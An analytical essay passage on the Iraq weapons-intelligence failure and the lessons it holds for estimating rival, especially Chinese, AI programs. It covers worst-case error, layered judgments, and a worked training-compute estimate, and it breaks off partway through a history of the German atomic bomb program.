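# Intelligence Reform After the Iraq Weapons Failure and the Estimation of Rival AI Programs

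## The Iraq failure and the question it raises about AI

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most believed it was also rebuilding a nuclear weapons program. The British government had published much the same conclusions a month earlier. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and experts who then searched the country found no such weapons and no revived programs. American and British official inquiries examined how the agencies had gone wrong, and new rules followed for collecting, analysing, wording and publishing intelligence. The same agencies now have to judge how advanced other countries, above all China, are in artificial intelligence. Much of the important information about foreign AI programs is also secret, and a false alarm could help start a war.

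### Who writes an intelligence estimate

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something a government cannot look up, such as the size of a rival's arsenal or the date by which the rival could build a new weapon. Analysts draw on intercepted messages, satellite photographs, agents' reports and published material, and fill the gaps by inference. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq intelligence, chaired by Lord Butler and usually called the Butler Review, divided the subjects of these judgments into secrets and mysteries (Committee of Privy Counsellors, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). Secrets, such as an enemy's order of battle, are hard to discover but knowable, while analysts can only judge mysteries, such as how a leader would react in certain circumstances.

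The most authoritative US intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment on one question. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts, drafts it, and the agencies then argue over the text. Since a 2004 reform law, the council has worked under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees with the majority can have its dissent printed in the estimate.

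Britain relies on the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which issues assessments agreed across government. The heads of the intelligence agencies sit on it with senior officials from the ministries that use their work, such as the Foreign Office. An Assessments Staff writes the drafts, and groups of experts usually debate them before the committee meets. In 2004 the staff had about 30 officials on loan from other departments. JIC papers carry no dissents. When members remain uncertain, they may set out alternative readings of the evidence, but, as the Butler Review observed, all of them must accept each reading as viable, and no reading is attributed to a department.

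### What the two governments said, and what searchers found

The U.S. Intelligence Community's October National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), opened by stating without qualification that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with ranges beyond the United Nations limit. The agencies added that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They had high confidence that the chemical and biological weapons existed, but only moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear one. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program because it found the evidence inadequate. The British Government's September dossier, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), told the public that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, had sought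 uranium from Africa, and could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led task force, searched for these weapons and programs. It reported in September 2004 that Iraq had possessed no chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear, chemical or biological programs. An April 2005 addendum left those conclusions unchanged, according to *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* (2005) by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy.

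### The two inquiries

The British inquiry came first. The Foreign Secretary announced it on 3 February 2004, and its five members published their report on 14 July. Their terms of reference covered intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in all "countries of concern" and on the trade in such weapons. On Iraq, they were to compare the intelligence that the government had "gathered, evaluated and used" before the war with what searchers found afterwards. They could therefore read policy papers as well as intelligence reports. On the day of publication, Butler (2004) acknowledged in *Statement by Lord Butler* that critics still thought the terms too narrow because they left out the reasons for going to war. Blair (2004) told the House of Commons the same day that the government fully accepted the report's conclusions.

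President George W. Bush set up the American inquiry in the same month, February 2004. Former senator Charles Robb and federal appeals judge Laurence Silberman led what became known as the Robb-Silberman Commission, or WMD Commission. It published its *Report to the President of the United States*, with 74 recommendations, on 31 March 2005. The commissioners judged the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. They found that one of the NIE's main claims, about missile ranges, had held up. They also studied Libya, where the agencies had done much better, and al-Qaeda's weapons work in Afghanistan.

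The commission was asked to explain why the agencies' assessments differed so much from what the Iraq Survey Group found, but it had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used those assessments. It interviewed many current and former officials, but asked them only how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. Its report is therefore a rich source on how an estimate comes to be wrong, but contains little about how much a wrong estimate influences the people who decide on war. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had published its own critical report on the agencies in the summer of 2004, was still investigating in the spring of 2005 whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence.

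### Worst-case error and three things it is not

The fault in the 2002 Iraq estimate that bears most directly on AI is worst-case error, which means presenting the most dangerous reading of thin evidence as the most likely one, or as established fact. The U.S. Intelligence Community admitted to having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, but in the same sentence put it at probably 100 metric tons or more, and possibly 500. It also stated as fact that Baghdad had mobile laboratories for making biological agents, a claim that relied heavily on an informant who was lying. This kind of claim is an error because it goes beyond the evidence, even if it turns out to be true.

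Governments also need warnings of small risks, and such a warning can be correct even if the event never happens. If analysts think a rival has a one-in-twenty chance of a breakthrough within the year, they should report that number, and a quiet year would not show that they were wrong. Even the 2002 estimate has a passage of roughly this form, in which the agencies described Iraq having enough material for a bomb by 2005 to 2007 as a "much less likely scenario". They were mistaken about the underlying program, but a reader could see how little weight to put on the date. The Robb-Silberman Commission took a similar view of the whole estimate, judging that if the agencies had relied openly on inference from Iraq's past conduct, they would still have been wrong, but far more defensibly.

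Deliberate distortion by politicians needs a different remedy, since rules about how analysts write can't bind a minister giving a speech. The commissioners found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and the analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons all denied that political pressure had altered their judgments. This clears the agencies of lying but not the politicians they served, whose conduct lay outside the inquiry. The Arms Control Association noted that the president and other officials had made definitive statements which the NIE, with its many caveats, did not appear to support. Honest error is also not always easy to tell from distortion, because a department can go along with a judgment without being ordered to. One analyst at the Department of Energy told the commission that the department had backed the nuclear judgment because it "didn't want to come out before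 the war" and contradict that judgment.

Intelligence agencies also underestimate weapons programs. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that they had underrated Iraq's nuclear program and missed some of its chemical weapons stores, and the shaken analysts resolved not to repeat the mistake. The Butler Review described how the memory of past failures leads to over-estimation the next time, which it called a well-known phenomenon. Before the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, analysts also underestimated how advanced al-Qaeda's biological weapons research was. A reform that merely lowered every estimate would replace overestimation with underestimation, so the post-Iraq reforms have to be judged by whether they brought claims closer to the evidence, whether that meant raising or lowering estimates.

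### What a rival's AI program consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Building them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house the chips, enough electricity to run a city, training data, and skilled researchers. Engineers measure the size of the effort by training compute, the total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Compute alone does not determine how good the model will be, because better training methods can get more out of the same chips. The finished model is a set of numbers, called parameters, stored in computer files. Some developers publish these files as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test. Others keep the files and sell access, and a company may use its best model internally for months before outsiders can try it.

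An intelligence agency can observe some aspects of a rival's AI work far better than others. Satellites can photograph a data centre and the power lines that feed it, and trade records may show where chips went. But nobody can photograph a training method, which exists in code and in the heads of a few people, or the abilities of an unreleased model. The Robb-Silberman Commission described much the same difficulty with chemical weapons, where analysts could collect very sharp pictures of a factory and still know little about any weapons work inside. In the Butler Review's glossary, a "programme" means that people and resources are at work under some management, and a "capability" means that the country could produce the weapon if it chose. Neither term means that the weapon exists. An analyst who sees a huge data centre and reports a finished AI system ignores these distinctions.

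*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives reasons why a government might fear such a program in another country. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. CNAS describes several ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China, including faster economic growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities. It also describes the danger that the builders lose control of the system, which a neighbour might fear even if it trusted the builders' intentions.

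CNAS judged that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. It also judged that AGI does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, at least not yet. Even so, it urged US policymakers to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also warned that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor observable. If so, leaders would learn of it mainly through estimates.

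The feared sequence begins with scraps of evidence, such as a new data centre, a burst of chip purchases, or a group of researchers who stop publishing. Analysts who remember earlier surprises take these as signs that the rival is close to a system that would give it a lasting military advantage. As the draft assessment circulates, "could" becomes "probably" and then "has". Leaders conclude that they have only months to act and that waiting will make the rival stronger. They order a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability rather than to counter an imminent attack. The targets might be data centres or chip factories in a country that has nuclear weapons.

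The last step is the least certain. Leaders can ignore an alarming estimate, and they can also attack after reading a careful one.

### How the agencies describe AI in public

The US agencies now publish nothing so dramatic about AI. Each year they issue an unclassified survey of threats, as the law requires. The latest is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from ODNI, the office that supports the DNI. The NIC prepared it with all the agencies, using information available on 14 March 2026. ODNI (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", one that aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It pointed to China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and to the advanced chips on which the largest models depend. It also insisted that humans must keep control of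 the machines. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the assessment gave AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, and treated it more as a force that shapes other threats than as a threat of its own.

ODNI did not claim in the AI pages that China is hiding a superior system. It assumed an American lead but did not estimate the size of that lead, give a figure for Chinese training compute, or assess unreleased models. It gave 2030 as China's target date but offered no odds that China will meet its goal. The agencies used "probably" and "almost certainly" about missiles and satellites elsewhere in the document, but used neither term about AI. They avoided the error of assuming the worst, largely by saying little that evidence could refute, though their classified views may be bolder.

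A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's analysis of cyber threats but faulted it for hedging elsewhere, including on a crisis over Taiwan. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that three US agencies had accused China in September of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An analyst could take this as a sign that Chinese laboratories are behind, since they find something worth copying, or that they are catching up quickly. The accusation alone is not evidence of a secret Chinese lead.

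### The stages of an estimate

An estimate of a rival's program passes through six stages, and people can introduce or catch errors at each one. In collection, agencies gather secret and public information and check whether their sources are sound. In analysis, they decide what the information means. This may include alternative analysis, which deliberately tests a judgment against other explanations, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate. In wording, analysts choose estimative language, the standard words and number ranges that express how likely a judgment is to be true. They also state a confidence level, which rates the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. In institutional review, other agencies and senior officials challenge the draft, agree to it or record a dissent. In publication, a government decides how much to release and in whose name, sometimes while it is seeking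 support for a policy. The last stage is the decision, when presidents and ministers may ask the analysts for more, set the estimate aside, or order an attack.

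## How the Iraq weapons estimate went wrong

Most of the errors in the October 2002 estimate predated it. The WMD Commission traced them through a decade of assessments and found that as late as December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps by Iraq towards a new nuclear program. Their view hardened after they obtained aluminium tubes, heard a defector's story about mobile germ laboratories, and studied satellite photographs of tanker trucks. Analysts misread all of this evidence as signs of active weapons programs, for reasons that go back to 1991.

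### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. Before the war, American analysts thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programs, defected in 1995, Iraq admitted making about 30,000 litres.

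Analysts concluded, correctly for 1990, that Iraq was good at hiding things and that a lack of evidence had misled them. But the Iraq Survey Group later established that Saddam had his undeclared chemical and biological stocks secretly destroyed in 1991, and that only a handful of people knew. In 1997 the agencies' nuclear experts still thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but said they could not be certain that it hadn't. The NIC later observed that by 2002 analysts feared another surprise like that of 1991.

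This memory was only part of the reason for the false estimate. For most of the 1990s, analysts wrote that Iraq wanted these weapons and could resume making them, which was a fair reading. But the memory made them more willing to believe alarming reports, and after UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts had little to check those reports against.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium-alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which holds most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them as casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

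Analysts could have checked the rocket explanation. The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in the Nasser rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, called rockets a highly unlikely use, which made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission found that the center's two main rocket analysts had not known the Nasser's dimensions, although an Energy Department assessment had listed them in August 2001. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

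It was harder to judge whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of that diameter could enrich uranium, but not well. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much enrichment. With the tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and the Energy Department thought no country would choose a route that required so many. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and pointed to older designs with thick-walled aluminium rotors. The argument was reasonable, but the agency did not test it fairly. In January 2003 its contractors spun the tubes, which seemed too weak. The CIA disputed the method, then accepted corrected results that the Energy Department found unconvincing.

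All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in a centrifuge. Many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) treated this agreement as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way.

The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes did little to correct the estimate, because the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The department based this view on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, signs that it was bringing its nuclear scientists back together, and reports that it had sought uranium in Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. Without the tubes, the CIA and the DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the program. Readers could not tell from the phrase "most agencies believe" that the majority had reached the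 same conclusion for incompatible reasons.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets. The strict specifications that had raised suspicion came largely from engineers who wanted to make the rockets more accurate and were afraid of a demanding boss.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from him. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, partly, it said, because he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000, for a medical check on part of his story, found that he had a bad hangover and spoke English very well, contrary to the foreign service's claim.

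The DIA's collectors did not try to establish whether Curveball was reliable. They saw themselves as a conduit and left it to the analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically sound, and it largely was. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, which showed that such a plant could exist but not that he had ever seen one.

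The agencies grew more confident in their wording as Curveball's reports accumulated. In December 2000 they cited credible reporting from a single source and cautioned that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced any biological agents. In October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. A year later the agencies had high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three such sources, each of whom provided a single report. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had failed to withdraw his report. Another recanted in 2003.

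The CIA had several warnings about Curveball. In April 2002 a second foreign service, though inclined to believe much of what he said, wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that his trailers supposedly took, but analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. That autumn a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be inventing things, and that the service would deny having said so. On 19 December 2002 an operations officer and a biological weapons analyst argued about him in front of an aide to the CIA's deputy director. The officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball and that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. The analyst answered that his reports were detailed, technically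 accurate and supported by another source. The aide trusted the analyst, whom he considered the master of the case.

The division chief told the WMD Commission he had warned both the deputy director and the director, George Tenet, but both men said they did not remember any such warning. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. Investigators in Iraq later learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret project began, and that he had been abroad at the time of an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

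### The tanker trucks

The agencies based their claim that Iraq was again making chemical weapons mainly on satellite photographs. In the spring of 2002 analysts noticed trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots at about eleven sites. Some were tankers of a type that analysts associated with Iraq's chemical weapons shipments in the 1980s, so they took them as a sign of chemical weapons. They inferred from the amount of traffic that Iraq had already distributed such weapons to its forces, and therefore that it must have resumed production within the past year. Earlier in 2002 the agencies had estimated the stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons. In October they raised their estimate to 100 to 500 metric tons and wrote that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the last year.

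The tankers could just as well have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire. The apparent surge in traffic could also have come from increased satellite coverage. The United States had more than doubled its coverage of suspected weapons sites on the advice of a 2000 study, and in March 2002 it began regularly photographing depots it had seldom looked at before. Analysts started to see more trucks that same month. They did not know how much the coverage had changed, so they could not tell whether Iraq was moving more trucks or the satellites were taking more pictures. An agency that had only recently begun to watch a rival's data centres could also mistake increased coverage for increased activity.

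### How suspicion became certainty

In all three cases the analysts began with a reasonable suspicion and then demanded proof that it was false. CIA nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Such information would have had trouble reaching the analysts, because CIA operations officers assumed that Iraqis who denied the weapons existed were repeating the official line, and did not think their reports worth passing on.

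Analysts also read missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The CIA told a senior policymaker in a memorandum that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed that the mobile plants were "well hidden". When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. A country with a hidden program might well behave this way, but so would a country with no program. Analysts who treat both the presence and the absence of evidence as support for their view can never learn that they are wrong. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said that it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise.

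Another fault was layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying the doubt forward. Suppose an argument has three independent steps, each 80% likely to be right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who still reports the conclusion at 80% has left out 29 percentage points of doubt. The other 49% is the chance that at least one step is wrong, not the chance that the conclusion is false, since other evidence might support it. The argument about the tankers was layered in this way, although the analysts never put numbers on its steps.

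The estimate was worse because its judgments about Iraq depended on one another. One senior analyst recalled that he and his fellow chemical weapons specialists had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the estimate would have thought that the evidence on each program strengthened the case for the other, without knowing that Curveball's false reports had strengthened both.

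As war approached, some analysts also deliberately leaned towards the worst case, because American troops would soon have to face whatever Iraq had. This is a legitimate way to prepare an army, but the analysts did not tell readers they were doing it. By contrast, a few months earlier the CIA's Counterterrorism Center had stated at the start of a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that its approach was "purposefully aggressive". Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the NIC, thought the habit of leaning towards the worst case was not limited to Iraq. In the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she wrote that analysts see warning as their core mission, that managers rarely discourage them from speculating about the worst case, and that suggesting things may be better than they look goes against their training.

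The president and other senior officials had been reading about Iraq's weapons long before the estimate appeared. The president's daily brief consisted of short articles, and the WMD Commission found that some of the headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. The articles cited several sources while relying heavily on one, and they used material from a known fabricator. A run of articles also looks like growing confirmation, even when all of them come from the same informant. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer was usually another article. After months of these briefs, a caveat on page 13 of a 90-page estimate was unlikely to change many minds.

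### Would better methods have changed the conclusion?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that better methods would have made the analysts less certain, but that given how Saddam had behaved, the most plausible conclusion would still have been that he had weapons programs. If Jervis is right, reforms to analysis can help estimates express uncertainty better but will often leave their main conclusions unchanged.

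Much of the WMD Commission's evidence supports this. Only six or seven senior Iraqi officials probably knew that Saddam had halted the programs, and his generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Even the most sceptical Americans did not conclude that the programs had ended. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim about the tubes but still thought a limited nuclear effort, at most, was possible. Its former head had discussed with other officials whether Saddam might have disarmed, and they dismissed the idea because they could see no reason for him to hide his disarmament. The commission doubted that more imaginative analysis would have led to the right answer.

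But not all of the estimate's conclusions rested on Saddam's past behaviour. Without the tubes, the CIA and the DIA would not have said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. If they had measured the rockets, they should have returned to their view of December 2000, that Iraq wanted a bomb but had taken no major steps towards one. If they had discounted Curveball, they would probably have returned to the older judgment that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, rather than the claim that it *had* them. The claim about renewed chemical production depended mainly on the trucks. Jervis's argument therefore holds for the general belief that Iraq was hiding something, and probably for a small chemical stockpile, but fails for the new and most alarming claims of 2002.

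Some evidence also favoured Iraq. According to Laipson, UN inspectors had begun in the mid to late 1990s to doubt that large stocks remained, while American analysts, who had little new information of their own, felt they ought to be tougher than the UN. After inspections resumed in late 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. Careful analysts might still have believed Iraq had weapons, but on this evidence they would have described a suspected remnant rather than a growing arsenal, a difference that could matter to leaders considering a preventive attack.

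### The dispute over political pressure

The WMD Commission found that politics had not distorted the analysis, a finding that was contested as soon as it was published. The commissioners relied on more than the analysts' denials. The CIA's ombudsman for complaints of politicization had also found no judgment that anyone had changed under pressure, though he thought no analysts in the agency's history had worked under more pressure to produce. The commission did acknowledge a climate that discouraged doubt. The senior intelligence officer for the region described a general conviction that war was coming, but said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had.

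In *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005), Joseph Cirincione, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the commission's work half a report. He objected that the commissioners had not questioned the president or Vice President Dick Cheney, and so could not know what had happened in Cheney's repeated meetings with CIA officials. He also pointed to two CIA analysts who had lost their posts after questioning the agency's claims about Iraqi weapons, and asked why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001.

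The objection about the mandate is sound. The story of the two analysts is weaker evidence, because they pressed for corrections in late 2003, after the invasion. It shows that managers did not want to admit a mistake, but not that anyone distorted the estimate in 2002. New evidence partly explains the timing of the change. Curveball's reports had been raising the biological estimate since 2000, and the CIA had formed its view of the tubes before the attacks of September 2001. Cirincione's point is strongest on chemical weapons, where the agencies raised their figures sharply within a few months in 2002, based on ambiguous photographs.

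Other critics looked for less direct pressure. Laipson thought it too narrow to ask analysts whether they had ever changed their words under pressure, because they worked for confident officials who openly disdained contrary views. Rovner (2012) went further and blamed the flawed estimates on a complete collapse in relations between the agencies and policymakers. The commission's interviews make it unlikely that officials simply dictated the judgments, but they cannot settle whether indirect pressure shaped them. Analysts who shared the prevailing belief would have had no reason to feel pushed, and those who kept their doubts to themselves would have had no altered drafts to show investigators.

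The dispute over blame also affects the remedy. The commissioners advised policymakers to press analysts harder about what they know and how they know it. Cirincione replied that nobody could judge this advice without first establishing whether too much pressure from the White House had caused the problem.

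## Intelligence on foreign science and technology

The dispute over the aluminium tubes was about engineering, but the people who knew most about the engineering did not settle it. Science and technology intelligence, the work of determining what other countries can invent and build, is a separate speciality. The agencies were weak at it well beyond Iraq, and an estimate of a rival's AI program would depend on it even more.

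### The 2004 warning and Recommendation 12

The WMD Commission based much of its criticism on an April 2004 study by the Intelligence Science Board, a panel that advised the head of US intelligence. The board concluded that the agencies' work on foreign science and technology was "not what it could be and not what the nation needs". A senior administration official told the commission's staff that the work was "mediocre at best".

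The board thought the agencies were particularly likely to be surprised by fast-changing technologies that anyone could buy. It worried most about biological attacks, nuclear threats, cyber warfare, the effect of commercial technology on foreign threats, and "Chinese technology leapfrogging", meaning that China might skip a generation of technology and reach the frontier. A powerful Chinese AI model would raise at least three of these worries. The board also found that analysts often described a foreign technology without explaining how it fitted the adversary's plans. An analyst makes the same mistake by reporting a large purchase of chips without saying who will use them or for what.

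The agencies were short of skilled analysts. They lost more than a third of their analysts between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and many of the best left because they could easily find other jobs. Managers told the commission that they struggled to keep technical specialists, who joined to work on their own subject and were then moved to another. Technical papers also brought little recognition, because the president's briefers found them too cumbersome for the daily brief. Today an agency that wants to hire someone who has trained a large AI model must also compete with companies that pay far more than a government can.

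In its chapter on analysis, the commission recommended that the DNI develop strategies for improving scientific, technical and weapons analysis (Recommendation 12). In the accompanying text, the commissioners asked the DNI to put one person in charge of this across all the agencies. They also wanted reviews of the analysts' work by outside experts, money for long-term research, and exercises such as red teams to guard against surprise.

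The White House (2005) accepted the aim that June but gave the task to two officials, one for science and technology and one for analysis. The first was already responsible for developing new equipment for American spies, and the second oversaw analysis on every subject, so foreign technology was only part of each job. In July 2006 ODNI was still surveying what technical analysts the agencies had and where they fell short, as a first step towards a strategy. It was further along with its own technology and was drawing up an investment plan for the agencies' research.

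### Who is responsible for foreign AI in 2026

ODNI's annual threat assessment now has a separate section on AI, next to the one on quantum computing. It is less clear who is responsible for studying other countries' AI. In July 2026 the House intelligence committee passed a bill that would create a chief AI officer for all 18 intelligence agencies. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the bill is meant to increase the agencies' own use of AI. Buying translation software for analysts is a different job from studying a laboratory in Hangzhou, though the two require some of the same knowledge.

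In October the DNI, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that he would lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. His combined role comes close to the single leader the commissioners wanted, since he has authority over the agencies and good reason to ask them about AI. But he now also helps make the policy that their analysis is supposed to inform. If he wants American companies to build faster, an alarming estimate of Chinese progress would strengthen his case, and the analysts who draft that estimate work for him.

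The agencies may also be out of practice. Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, observed that for decades the US government has not organised itself to steal technological secrets.

### Estimating a hidden AI effort from its inputs

Suppose an agency suspects that a rival is secretly training a large model. It cannot examine the model, so it estimates the size of the effort from what the rival put in:

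training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly by waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, would together perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that training could take millions of chips by 2030.

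The analyst has to infer most of these numbers. Customs records or electricity use might give a chip count. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site that uses 140 megawatts could be running 100,000 of them. But it could also be running a larger number of older, slower chips. Utilisation depends on the network between the chips and the skill of the engineers, which satellites cannot photograph.

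A cautious analyst might therefore let the number of chips range from 50,000 to 200,000, and utilisation from 25% to 45%. The highest estimate of compute is about seven times the lowest. Training methods add more uncertainty, because a laboratory whose methods are three times as efficient can build the same model with a third of the compute. If the rival's methods could be anywhere from a third to three times as efficient as the analyst assumes, the spread grows to about 65-fold.

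| Case | Chips | Utilisation | Calculations performed (FLOP) | Adjusted for unknown methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 25% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Central | 100,000 | 35% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| High | 200,000 | 45% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

Chinese laboratories have put a lot of work into making their models more efficient. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, gave examples in written testimony to the House select committee on China. DeepSeek found a way to use less computing for the step that relates each word in a text to the others, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot redesigned the same step so that its models can handle very long texts with far less computing and memory. Alibaba and others compress their models by using less precise number formats. The laboratories published much of this work, so analysts can account for it in their estimates, but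 not for methods that a laboratory keeps secret.

Copying also makes compute a less reliable guide to a laboratory's ability, because a laboratory that distils another model needs less compute to reach a given level. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

The 65-fold spread overstates the uncertainty because it applies only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the combined 90% range is only about 14-fold, from roughly 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An analyst who multiplies the highest chip count by the highest utilisation and the best possible methods gets nearly eight times the central estimate, although each step looks defensible on its own. The Iraq analysts layered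 their judgments in much the same way. The errors may not be independent, however, because an agency that underrates a laboratory's engineers will probably underestimate both their utilisation and their methods.

The formula also assumes that the agency has found the right chips and knows what they are being used for. A busy data centre may be running models for customers rather than training them, and the training may be happening in another country. In the spring of 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described two loopholes in US export controls that let Chinese firms rent advanced chips in foreign data centres or rent computing power directly from data centres in the United States. An analyst who counted only the chips in China would have missed this computing power. One advantage of rented chips for an intelligence agency is that the provider keeps records.

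### The German atomic bomb and the missile gap

American governments have twice greatly overestimated a rival's most advanced weapons program by reasoning from its inputs. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how able their former colleagues were and noticed that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. After conquering Norway, Germany also controlled the main source of heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. Allied scientists concluded that they were in a race and might be losing. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the heavy-water plant in February 1943, and American bombers struck it that November.

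The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to modest reactor research. British intelligence suspected this by early 1944. The Americans got their proof from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe and seized laboratories, papers and people. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg in November 1944 and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was far from building one. The following April the team reached Haigerloch, where German physicists had built their last experimental reactor in a cave. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction. By then the United States had nearly finished its own bomb, which it had started work on because it feared Germany would build one.

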